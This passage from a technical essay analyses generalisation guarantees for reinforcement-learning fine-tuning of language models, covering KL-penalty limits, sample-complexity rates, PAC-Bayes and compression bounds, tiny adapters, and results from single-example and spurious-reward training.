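| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO on maths | 53.8% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO on mixed tasks | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Supervised | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | GRPO on maths and code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO on maths | 91.7% |

Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the BF16 values stay the same. At their learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a weight of 0.01 typically has to move in one direction for about 13 steps before its rounded value changes. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of changed weights grows as training continues. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared.

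Even so, the sparsity can lower the count, because the model that runs is the rounded one. Suppose 20% of the weights change and each can take any 16-bit value. The new values contribute 0.2 × 11.1, or 2.2 per parameter, and identifying which weights changed adds another 0.5. The total is 2.7 per parameter instead of 11.1. The developer doesn't have to predict the 20%, because allowing for every possible share adds only about ln d for the whole model.

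Mukherjee and colleagues showed that training only the changed weights, with the rest frozen, almost exactly reproduces the full run. But they identified those weights from a finished run, so the choice of weights depends on the training prompts. It would therefore be wrong to set d to 20% of 7 billion, as if only those weights were trainable. The extra 0.5 per parameter accounts for the choice of weights.

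Zhu and colleagues tested a way of choosing parameters that avoids this problem. They used only the pretrained model to select about 70% of the parameters, mainly small weights and those outside its dominant directions. Training only these parameters closely followed the full run and reached similar accuracy, so a developer could legitimately reduce d by about 30%. An earlier run on different prompts might also help to choose the weights. In one query matrix, the sets of weights that changed in different runs from the same model overlapped by 58% on average, compared with 43% expected by chance.

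The total movement is small compared with the model. With the tighter limit on Adam's steps, the distance of 118 is about 11% of a norm of 1,040. Zhu and colleagues also compared the singular values of the weight matrices, which describe how strongly each matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Reinforcement learning barely changed them, while supervised fine-tuning changed them much more.

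The rank of the change is harder to interpret. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates had between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum possible rank, which suggests that training used almost every direction. Zhu and colleagues cite a report that adapters of rank 1 can match full training in reinforcement learning. These findings are compatible because small scattered changes, including rounding errors, give a matrix full rank even if a single direction accounts for nearly all the improvement. The success of small adapters doesn't reduce d for a run that trained every weight, so a developer who wants to use the smaller d in the guarantee has to restrict the run to an adapter before training starts.

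## What the KL penalty limits

Su and Wu count the KL penalty among the practices that keep a model's parameters in a bounded set. The penalty can't do that, because it depends only on response probabilities, and very different parameters can produce the same probabilities. This is true of both adapters and full training. A language model computes each token's score from that token's row of an output matrix, and only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. If the output matrix is separate from the input embeddings, adding the same vector to every row therefore leaves the policy unchanged. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, adding a vector of length 10,000 moves the parameters by 2.2 million and keeps the KL divergence at 0. The vector can be any length, so no bounded set contains all the parameter settings that have a small penalty.

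The KL penalty limits response probabilities only on average. A policy that does at least as well as the reference model on the penalised objective can't have a penalty larger than the reward it gains. With rewards between 0 and R, its average KL divergence is therefore at most R/β, which is 10 for R = 1 and β = 0.1. The policy could still have a divergence of 1,000 on one prompt in 100 and 0 on the rest. The penalty limits the probabilities of individual responses even less. Suppose the reference model gives a response a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, and a new policy writes it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The response is now 10³⁸ times as likely, but the divergence is only 0.87.

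Theorists who need a limit on the probability ratio therefore can't derive it from a limit on the average divergence. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) separately assumes a limit on the ratio for every policy whose average divergence is below a threshold.

A policy can memorise the training answers and still have a small divergence on every prompt. Suppose the reference model gives a right answer half the time and a wrong one half the time on every problem. A policy that always gives one of the two for each problem has a divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69, per prompt. At β = 0.1, memorising all the training answers this way adds a penalty of 0.07 and raises the training reward by 0.5.

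### The reference model, reweighted

The penalty does determine the form of the best policy. For a single prompt, let r(y) be the reward of response y, and define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference model's responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) gives β·ln(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·ln Z. Substituting that into the penalised objective gives, for any policy π,

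E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π\*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the best policy, and every other policy falls short of it by exactly β·KL(π‖π\*).

If rewards lie between 0 and R, then exp(r(y)/β) lies between 1 and exp(R/β), and so does its average Z. The ratio π\*(y)/π_ref(y) therefore lies between exp(−R/β) and exp(R/β). Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that earlier theorists largely overlooked this property.

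With a pass-or-fail reward, if the reference model solves a problem with probability p, π\* solves it with probability p·e^(1/β)/(p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p). The table shows how this probability changes with β.

| β | Largest possible increase in a response's probability | Success on a problem the reference model solves 1% of the time | Success on one it solves once in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
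| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | About 22,000 times | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.01 | About 3 × 10⁴³ times | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The limit applies to the whole response, whatever its length. Spread evenly over 8,192 tokens, a 22,000-fold increase makes each token 0.12% more likely. At β = 0.01, the increase is 1.2% per token.

For easier problems, the increase is far below the limit. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, no policy can raise the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of 100. Since π\* raises the probability of every correct response by the same factor, none becomes more than 100 times as likely. At β = 0.01, the largest increase therefore depends almost entirely on how rarely the reference model solves the hardest problems, and hardly on β.

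The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the probabilities that a target policy and the reference model give to the same response. When the target is π\*, a bounded reward and a KL penalty together keep the coefficient below exp(R/β) for every reference model. Both are needed, because exp(r(y)/β) has no upper limit if the reward is unbounded, and an optimal policy may put all its probability on one correct response if there is no penalty. If the reference model gives each of that response's 8,192 tokens a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹⁴, so the coefficient is about 10⁷⁹⁴.

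The limit also holds only for the exact optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes PPO as one approximate optimiser for the penalised objective, so a trained policy can exceed the limit on some responses. Clipping the sampled log-ratios, as in the objective that Tang and colleagues analyse, can remove the limit. With β = 0.01 and a clip at 10, the penalty on a response is at most 0.1 however likely the response becomes, while the reward for a correct answer is 1.

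Reweighting can't produce a response that has zero probability under the reference model. A softmax gives every token some probability, but software that samples only from the 50 most likely tokens gives the rest zero. If the penalty uses those truncated probabilities, any policy that can produce an excluded token has infinite divergence from the reference model.

### Why the error can shrink faster

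In practice a learner has to estimate the reward, and it uses the estimate to reweight the reference model. Suppose two responses are equally good and the reference model writes each half the time. The learner's estimate is 0.01 too high for the first and 0.01 too low for the second. With β = 0.1, the learner writes the first response 55% of the time and, by the formula above, falls short of the optimum by 0.0005. If more data halve both errors, the share drops to 52.5% and the shortfall drops to a quarter, 0.000125.

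In general, when reward errors are small, the shortfall is about their variance across responses divided by 2β. These errors typically shrink like 1/√n with n samples, so the shortfall shrinks like 1/(βn). Without a penalty, a learner picks the response with the highest estimated reward. If the true rewards differ by just under 0.02, the same errors can make it pick the worse response and lose almost 0.02. This possible loss is proportional to the errors, so it shrinks only like 1/√n.

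Ignoring other factors, the penalised learner needs about 1/(βε) samples for an error of ε, compared with 1/ε² for the unpenalised one. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, it needs 1,000 samples instead of 10,000. But the quadratic approximation holds only when the reward errors are small compared with β. Larger errors cause a loss roughly proportional to their size, as they do without a penalty. In the example run with β = 0.01, a reward error of 0.05 is above β, so the penalty does not reduce the number of samples needed.

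### Learning while choosing the responses

The theorems that establish fast rates treat a prompt as a context and a whole response as one action. They also assume that the learner can sample exactly from the reweighted policy for any reward estimate.

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that writes a response to each new prompt and observes a noisy reward. The learner adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses it has little data on, so it tries them more often. The paper bounds the learner's regret, the total shortfall on the penalised objective over T rounds, by a quantity that grows with ln T instead of √T. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million raises √T from 100 to 1,000 but ln T only from 9.2 to 13.8.

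This result requires a known class of reward functions that contains the true one, but it doesn't require the reference model's responses to cover those of the best policy. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of functions in the class, or of its covering number if the class is infinite. It also grows with the eluder dimension, which measures how often a reward function that fits all the earlier prompts and responses can still mispredict the reward for a new one. For problems with H decisions, the bound gains a factor of H². That factor would be about 67 million if each of 8,192 tokens counted as a decision, but treating the whole response as a single action avoids it.

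In the example run, the true reward function indicates whether any response to any problem is correct, including problems the developer hasn't seen. The class must therefore contain a function that grades all of these responses correctly. Su and Wu's theorem doesn't require this assumption. If the class consists of neural networks with billions of parameters, the logarithm of its covering number is also in the billions, so most of the sample requirement remains even with a better dependence on ε.

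Wu, Yang and colleagues prove a logarithmic regret bound for learning from preference labels without an exploration bonus. Their learner compares a response from its current policy with one from the reference model. The limit on probability ratios means that the current policy gives each response at least exp(−1/β) times its probability under the reference model, so it keeps exploring. That exploration can be very slow, and the regret bound contains a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The bound also assumes a finite class of preference models that contains the true one, and a finite eluder dimension.

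*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) determines when the fast rate begins in the simplest case, with K possible responses to a single prompt. It assumes no reward class, so the learner must estimate each response's reward separately. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret grows like √(KT) until the number of rounds T reaches about K/β², and stays near K/β after that. With 100 responses, the fast rate begins after about 10,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and about a million at β = 0.01. The paper's lower bounds nearly match these rates, so no algorithm could do much better in the worst case.

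### Learning from recorded responses

With a fixed dataset, the learner can't try responses whose rewards are uncertain. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves a 1/ε rate when prompts are independent, responses are sampled from the reference model, and each response has a noisy reward. The result requires the reward class to contain the true reward and its covering number to grow at most polynomially as the covering distance shrinks.

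Earlier 1/ε results required the data to cover every policy in the class. Zhao, Ji and colleagues need coverage only of π\*, because their learner subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each estimated reward. Without the margin, the policy could put much of its probability on a rarely recorded response whose estimated reward was high by chance. Their coverage measure depends on the reward class. Data on one response can count towards coverage of another if functions in the class that agree on the first must also nearly agree on the second. In simulations with two possible responses, the shortfall fell roughly in proportion to 1/n and was larger when coverage was weaker.

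They also show that a different penalty can remove coverage from the bound. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared difference between each probability ratio and 1. If the penalty uses half the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence, the best policy raises a response's probability by at most a factor of 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.01, that factor is 101, compared with 3 × 10⁴³ for the KL penalty. The sample requirement still includes the covering number and a factor of 1/β.

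*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves a 1/ε rate for the forward KL divergence, which averages the log-ratio over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's. The proof assumes finite sets of prompts and responses and coverage of the best policy.

*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) proves a 1/ε rate for learning from recorded preferences, even when the software randomly flips some labels to protect annotators' privacy. The result assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, coverage of the best policy and a reward class with a finite covering number. When the privacy parameter is 1, the software flips 27% of the labels, which makes 10,000 labels about as useful as 2,100 unflipped ones. The bound also has a factor that grows exponentially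 with the reward range, because lopsided preferences are hard to learn from.

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly exact rates for S prompts with A possible responses each, when the learner knows only that the rewards lie between 0 and 1. The required sample size is proportional to S, A and the coverage coefficient C of the best policy. But a learner that estimates each prompt's rewards separately learns nothing about prompts outside the data, so the theorem can't support claims about them.

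### The sharp rates of November 2026

*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) extends nearly exact rates to problems with many steps. The learner is told the rewards but not how actions change the state, and it can use a simulator to sample the result of any action in any state. With K state–action pairs and an effective length of H steps, it needs about K·H³/(ε·max{ε, β}) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors and a smaller K·H term. No algorithm can do substantially better over a wide range of ε. Earlier guarantees that scaled as 1/ε grew as H⁵.

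The maximum in this formula determines when the penalty begins to help. For an error of 0.01, a learner with β = 0.1 needs a tenth as many samples as one without a penalty, but a learner with β at or below 0.01 needs about as many as one without. In Liu's simulations with H = 40, the shortfall first fell in proportion to the inverse square root of the sample size and later in proportion to the inverse of the sample size, as the theorem predicts.

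Liu assumes no reward class or covering number, and the upper bound doesn't depend on how the reference model distributes probability. The bound depends instead on the number K, which is very large for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the first three tokens of a response to one prompt already give about 10¹⁴ pairs of a preceding text and a next token.

The dependence on length also comes from Liu's hard examples returning to the same uncertain state about H times, which repeats the same error. Without such returns, the leading error term grows at most like H². Text generation never returns to an earlier state, because the text gets longer with every token. For plain text, the next state isn't uncertain either. In the example run, the learner doesn't know which answers to fresh problems are right, but Liu's theorem assumes the rewards are known. The theorem is a closer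 fit for an agent whose tools give unpredictable replies.

The table compares the rates, leaving out constants and most logarithms. N is the size or covering number of the reward or preference class, E is the eluder dimension of that class, and D² is the coverage measure used by Zhao, Ji and colleagues. Rewards are between 0 and 1.

| Result | Data | Samples for an error of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Ye and colleagues | Rewards for responses the learner chooses | E·ln N/(βε) |
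| Zhao, Ji and colleagues | Recorded rewards | D²·ln N/(βε) |
| Wu, Yang and colleagues | Recorded preferences | e^(1/β)·ln N/(βε) |
| Ji, Di and colleagues | Recorded rewards for S prompts with A responses each | S·A·C/(ε·max{ε, β}) |
| Liu | Simulated transitions, with known rewards | K·H³/(ε·max{ε, β}) |

### What the learner is near-optimal at

All these rates measure the shortfall on the penalised objective, but developers usually care about the share of problems solved. With β = 0.1, a learner that is optimal on the penalised objective solves only 2.2% of the problems that the reference model solves once in a million attempts.

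A small penalised shortfall also doesn't guarantee a similarly small loss of reward. A shortfall of ε means a KL divergence of ε/β from π\*, so by Pinsker's inequality the average reward can differ from that of π\* by up to √(ε/(2β)). To guarantee a solve rate within 5 percentage points of π\*'s, a learner with β = 0.1 needs a penalised shortfall of at most 0.0005. At the fast rate this takes about 20,000 samples, before the other factors in the table, compared with 400 at the ordinary 1/ε² rate for an error of 0.05. This conversion is a worst case, but it shows that the penalised rate can't simply replace the ordinary one.

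Reducing the KL penalty's weight, β, brings the penalised and unpenalised objectives closer together but removes the fast rate. Liu calculates that, for general rewards, β must be smaller than the target error ε if the penalty is used only to approximate the best unpenalised policy. The number of samples needed then grows as 1/ε² again.

When β is very large, the guarantee is trivial because the reference model meets it without any training. For a single response with a reward between 0 and 1, the reference model's penalised reward is within 1/(8β) of the optimum. At β = 2.5, that bound is 0.05, which is small enough to meet the target.

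Kang raises a different objection, that the penalised measure can understate progress. The measure requires the learner to reproduce the whole distribution π\*, including the probabilities of inferior responses. A reward model may rank the best response first while its reweighted policy is still inaccurate. This matters more to a developer who uses the reward model to select one answer from several than to one who releases the policy itself.

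### Training with little or no penalty

Some prominent training recipes use a very small penalty or none. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 gives β = 0.001 for R1-Zero. The DAPO recipe of the same year drops the penalty because a model that learns long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Khatri and colleagues also leave it out of their 2025 scaling experiments.

At β = 0.001 and R = 1, the limit on the probability ratio is about 2 × 10⁴³⁴, and the fast rates apply only when the target error is below a tenth of a percentage point. The example run's 10,000 prompts are too few to measure even one policy's success rate that precisely. With no penalty, the ratio has no limit and the general rate is 1/ε².

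The clip on policy updates in PPO and GRPO compares the new policy with the one that generated the current batch of rollouts. That policy changes throughout training, so the clip doesn't replace the penalty. If each of 100 batches made a token 20% more likely, the token would end up about 80 million times as likely as at the start.

Su and Wu's theorem still holds without the penalty, because its formula doesn't contain β. A limited number of small steps still bounds the parameters, and the class is still finite because the number of stored models is finite. The ordinary guarantee of uniform convergence still applies, and only the additional results about π\* are lost.

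Zhao, Ye and colleagues suggest that KL regularisation helps explain why language models improve so much with tens of thousands of samples, and they cite DeepSeek-R1 as an example. Published training recipes give reason to doubt this. R1-Zero used a KL penalty too weak for the fast rates to matter at ordinary accuracies, and DAPO's model scored 50 on the AIME 2024 maths competition without a KL penalty.

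## Putting numbers into the guarantee

With all 7 billion parameters trainable, the example run, which has 10,000 prompts, would need about 4 trillion to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 between its average reward on training prompts and on fresh ones. This figure comes from counting the models that 16-bit storage can hold. Each parameter adds 11.1 to the natural logarithm of the count, and dividing 7 billion × 11.1 by 2 × 0.1² gives 3.9 × 10¹².

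Su and Wu's formula also includes ln(12·L_seq·B/ε), which is 20 for a radius of 118, a limit of 8,192 tokens and an L_step of about 4. Nobody knows the true L_step, but a value a million times larger would raise the logarithm only to 34. The table uses 20 throughout, with a failure probability of 0.05.

| Trainable parameters | Method | Prompts for a gap of 0.1 | Limit on the gap at 10,000 prompts |
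|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Count of stored models | 4 × 10¹² | 1,970 |
| 7 billion | Su and Wu's cover | 3 × 10¹³ | 5,300 |
| 1 million (an adapter) | Count of stored models | 6 × 10⁸ | 24 |
| 1 million (an adapter) | Su and Wu's cover | 4 × 10⁹ | 63 |

All four limits are vacuous. Getting within 0.1 of the best policy would take about four times as many prompts, because the gap would have to be at most 0.05.

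More rollouts per prompt wouldn't help. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's answers to the same maths problem agree. Four answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to the same problem gave only as much information about the model's success rate as 1.3 answers to different problems. At that level of agreement, the example run's 160,000 rollouts are worth about 14,500 independent ones.

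### How many parameters 10,000 prompts allow

The same calculation gives the largest class for which the guarantee is informative with a given number of prompts. A gap of 0.1 requires 184 prompts plus about 555 for each 16-bit parameter, so 10,000 prompts are enough for 17 parameters. For a gap of 0.05, they are enough for 4. With 10,000 prompts, the bound is vacuous above about 1,800 parameters.

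Most adapters that practitioners call small are far above this. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a rank-32 adapter, trained on 100 problems to imitate a model trained with reinforcement learning, matched that model's accuracy on two maths tests. The adapter had 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the base model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, 0.3% is 21 million parameters, which gives a limit of 108 on the gap at 10,000 prompts. Even a rank-1 adapter on Llama3-8B has about 3 million parameters, which gives a limit of 41.

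Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained far fewer parameters. Their method, TinyLoRA, first finds the two directions that each frozen weight matrix stretches most. It then changes the matrix only along those directions, using a weighted sum of fixed random 2-by-2 matrices. The weights in that sum are the only trainable numbers, and many layers can share them. If every layer shares them, a single number can adjust the whole network.

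They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 maths word problems. Thirteen parameters raised its accuracy on separate test problems from 76% to 91%, and 120 parameters raised it to 95%. Thirteen 16-bit numbers occupy 208 bits, so there are at most 2²⁰⁸ possible policies. With 10,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, the limit on the gap is

√( (208·ln 2 + ln 40) / 20,000 ) ≈ 0.086.

For the 7,500 problems in GSM8K, the bound on the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on fresh problems is 0.099. If the model solved 91% of its training problems, the theorem would therefore guarantee at least 81% on fresh ones.

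The starting point determines whether this certifies an improvement. In a second experiment, on 8,523 harder problems, Morris and colleagues took their baselines from an earlier paper, where the same model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K. Training thirteen parameters then raises it to 91.8%. A 9-point margin can confirm a gain from 76% to 91%, but not one from 88.2% to 91.8%. The lower baseline may partly reflect answer style. Morris and colleagues suggest the model already has the knowledge, and that training mainly changes its style, for example by making its answers longer.

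The next table shows the average score on six maths tests in that second experiment, alongside the limit on the gap for a run with 10,000 prompts.

| Trainable parameters | Average score | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3% | 0.014 |
| 13 | 50.1% | 0.086 |
| 49 | 49.6% | 0.17 |
| 196 | 53.2% | 0.33 |
| 392 | 54.4% | 0.47 |
| 6,272 | 53.8% | 1.9 |
| 100,352 | 54.6% | 7.5 |
| 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 2,055 |

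Training all 7.6 billion parameters instead of 392 gains less than a point and makes the bound useless. A developer who wants a guarantee would lose little here by training only 392, though a bound of 0.47 is still very loose.

Llama responds less well. Morris and colleagues found that it barely improved with fewer than five parameters and needed about 500 to reach 85% on GSM8K. All their results are for maths. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) points out that the 13-parameter result concerns models already tuned to follow instructions. It also cites work in which training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed half of the performance gap.

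Kulkarni and colleagues tried the method on ten models, replacing gradient updates with a direct search over the few trainable parameters. With at most four parameters, the search improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by up to 12.3 points on GSM8K. The best gains were 2.7 points for Llama3.1-8B and 1.1 for Mistral-7B, and DeepSeek-7B didn't improve. These last three models solved only 1% to 3% of their training problems, so under GRPO, all four rollouts earned the same reward in at least 90% of groups, and those groups produced no update.

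Making a class larger doesn't reliably help the optimiser either. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) finds that training with GRPO can collapse abruptly when an adapter's rank is high enough. Earlier work by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab found no such collapse and matched full fine-tuning with a rank-16 adapter. *Structure Over Scale* attributes the difference to batch size, run length and learning-rate schedule, and finds no single rank at which training fails.

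### Which choices the developer has to count

The figure of 0.086 holds only if the trained model can be reconstructed from the 208 bits and what the developer fixed before seeing the training prompts. The developer must fix the random matrices, the directions, the pattern of sharing and the decoding settings before then.

Trying several learning rates doesn't loosen the bound. Morris and colleagues tried seven at each size and kept the best, but every run with the same parameterisation ends at one of the same 2²⁰⁸ policies. The bound covers all of them at once, so the developer can also stop early, restart or change the optimiser without loosening it.

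Choosing between parameterisations adds to the bit count, but only slightly. If a developer tries 1,000 sets of random matrices and keeps the best, identifying it takes 10 more bits, which raises the limit from 0.086 to 0.088. When the options differ in size, the total is the size of the chosen adapter plus the bits needed to identify it. Morris and colleagues chose two directions per matrix after comparing several values on smaller models, so a strict count would add a few bits for that choice too.

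The base model must also be independent of the training prompts. If its pretraining data included them, which is a real risk with public maths datasets, the class of policies depends on those prompts before reinforcement learning starts, and the theorem no longer applies.

Very small classes can still overfit slightly. The search by Kulkarni and colleagues scores about 500 candidate adapters, each on a random batch of problems. With a four-parameter adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the estimated gain on training problems was 2.3 points, but accuracy on held-out problems fell. Picking the highest of hundreds of noisy scores favours candidates that scored well by luck. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, had more room to improve, and its estimated gains of 4.6 to 9.2 points were close to its held-out gains.

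### Paying for one policy instead of the whole class

A union bound has the same complexity term for every policy. A PAC-Bayes bound lets the developer vary the term between policies by choosing a probability distribution P over them, called the prior, before seeing the prompts. Training then produces a distribution Q, the posterior, which may put all its weight on one policy. The complexity term is KL(Q‖P), which is small if P already gave high probability to the policies that training found. If P is uniform over N policies and Q puts all its weight on one, the term is ln N, as in the union bound.

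Tang and colleagues prove such a bound for language-model training. For a fixed reward between 0 and 1 and no KL penalty, the gap in the average over Q is at most

√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(8/δ)) / (2n) )

plus a rollout term, which is a quarter as large with 16 rollouts per prompt. A learned reward or a clipped KL penalty adds further errors that don't shrink with n.

One special case is choosing among M saved checkpoints. The guarantee then depends on M only through ln M, but comparing the checkpoints still requires fresh prompts.

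The second case treats the late stage of stochastic gradient descent as random motion around a local optimum, which gives a Gaussian posterior. The prior is a Gaussian around a starting point. For an ordinary language model, the resulting complexity is still too large. If both distributions add independent noise of standard deviation σ to every weight, the complexity term is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². A gap of 0.1 at 10,000 prompts requires this term to be at most about 195. If training moved the whole model by a distance of only 1, σ would have to be at least 0.05, which is four times the average size of a weight in Qwen2.5-7B and large enough to ruin the model.

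The derivation also assumes that the objective curves downwards in every direction around the optimum. But in an ordinary language model, some directions have no curvature, such as shifts of the output matrix that leave the policy unchanged. The example run also stops long before its parameters could settle into a stable distribution. With plain gradient descent and learning rates that add up to 0.001, the parameters move only about 0.1% of the way to the optimum along a direction with a curvature of 1.

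Zhu and colleagues' work on verifiable rewards uses a prior that favours models with short descriptions. They first train a teacher, a rank-64 adapter on Qwen3.5-4B, with ordinary reinforcement learning. They then train a student with 3,984 parameters to match the teacher's token probabilities on the student's own responses. Finally, they round each parameter to one of five values and compress the result. Only the student's bits count towards the description length, because they are enough to rebuild the model without the teacher. These include 80 bits for the five values and 4 for the choice among ten levels of rounding.

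The table lists the sizes they report and the gap their formula computes between the student's measured accuracy and its guaranteed accuracy. The last column shows that gap for the same student with only 10,000 training prompts.

| Task | Training prompts | Bits | Distance, in points | With 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 | 61 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 | 41 |
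| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 | 43 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 | 62 |

On all four tasks, the guaranteed accuracy is 9 to 51 points higher than the base model's measured accuracy. These are the first informative bounds for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards at this scale. However, the students keep only 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Ordinary adapters on the same model gave vacuous bounds even at rank 1, and training the small adapter directly by reinforcement learning lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15% on average.

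A held-out test gives a tighter guarantee. Zhu and colleagues measure accuracy on 4,096 of the training prompts. If those prompts had been kept out of training, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee with 95% confidence that the true accuracy was at most 1.9 points below the measured one, for a model of any size. When Zhu and colleagues evaluate a student on a different kind of task, they do use held-out labelled prompts from the new task, so the complexity term disappears. The compression bound is more useful as an explanation, because it shows that a policy with a few thousand bits of adjustment can't have reached a high score on half a million problems by memorising them.

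### How much a single prompt matters

Algorithmic stability is another way to get a guarantee that doesn't depend on the size of the class. An algorithm is stable if replacing one training prompt hardly changes how well the trained policy does on any prompt. A stable algorithm can't fit its training prompts very closely, so the policy's training average is a fair estimate of its true average.

Li and colleagues apply this to training with a KL penalty. The reward is again linear in d known features, and the learner observes it directly. The policy must be the reference model reweighted according to a weighted sum of the same features. The gradient of the training objective at weights θ is then V(θ\* − θ), where θ\* is the true weight vector and V measures how much each combination of features varies among the policy's responses to the training prompts. When the gradient is zero, θ matches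 θ\* in every direction along which the features vary in the training data. Two training sets that cover the same directions therefore lead to the same behaviour in those directions.

New prompts could still depend on directions that the training data miss. Li and colleagues rule this out with their feature-coverage assumption, which says that for any prompt and response, the part of the features outside the covered directions has length at most order 1/n. This must hold even for rare prompts. Suppose one problem in 10,000 involves knot theory and needs a feature of its own. With 10,000 training prompts, there is a 37% chance that none involves knot theory, in which case that entire feature lies outside the covered directions.

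Under these assumptions, the trained policy falls short of the best one by an amount proportional to 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of features d doesn't appear in this rate, but it can still affect the constant, which grows as the smallest positive variance in V shrinks. If the features have length at most 1 and vary in k directions, that variance is at most 1/k. With rewards between −1 and 1, 10,000 prompts and a failure probability of 0.05, the smallest bound the formula can give on the train–test gap is about 8.5 for k = 1 and 88 for k = 100.

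Li and colleagues also analyse optimisation, which Su and Wu leave out. After T steps of gradient ascent on the full training set, the error has an extra term proportional to T^(−1/4). With one random prompt per step, the term is proportional to T^(−1/8). Matching the 1/√n rate takes n² steps in the first case and n⁴ in the second. For 10,000 prompts, that is 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ steps respectively, compared with about 1,000 in a typical run. Li and colleagues' simulations, with 24 and 32 features, agree with the predicted rates.

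### Results that the size of the class doesn't explain

Some training runs improve test scores even when all of these bounds are useless. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of a single maths problem. Its score on the MATH-500 test rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on about 1,200 problems. The model soon solved the training problem nearly every time, but its test score kept rising long afterwards. With n = 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a gap of 1.36 even for a single policy fixed in advance, so no argument based on sampled prompts can explain the improvement.

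In a later version of the paper, Wang, Yang and colleagues estimate that only 8.6 of the 37.6 points gained go beyond correcting the format of the answers. They also used an earlier run on the larger set to choose the problem, so the whole method relied on more than one problem.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with wrong or meaningless rewards and measured the gain on MATH-500. Correct rewards added 29.1 points, rewards for wrong answers added 24.1, and random rewards added 21.4. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from wrong or meaningless ones. Shao, Li and colleagues attribute the difference to habits from pretraining. The Qwen model often reasons by writing code, which suits these problems, and training made it do so more often, whatever the reward.

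The learnability theorem applies only trivially to a random reward. If every response earns 1 with probability one half and 0 otherwise, every policy has an expected reward of 0.5, so every policy is optimal. The guarantee therefore holds whether or not the model gets better at maths.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation for the large gains from spurious rewards in *Reasoning or Memorization?* They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. It never did so on a test published after the model. When they trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved it consistently, but random rewards didn't. The large gains may therefore depend on the model having already seen the test problems, and may be weak evidence of how it would do on new ones.

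The training method also matters when the class stays the same. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game in which four cards must combine to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the text version, reinforcement learning raised the test score from 11.5% to 15.0%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. On a navigation task with changed directions, reinforcement learning raised the score from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. These results fall outside the guarantee because the rules changed between training and test.

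The contrast is also less general than the paper's title suggests. Reinforcement learning worked only when it started from a model that had already been through some supervised fine-tuning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the supervised model's failure to training on a fixed instruction template. With varied instructions and worked reasoning in the training data, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on the card game and a puzzle game.

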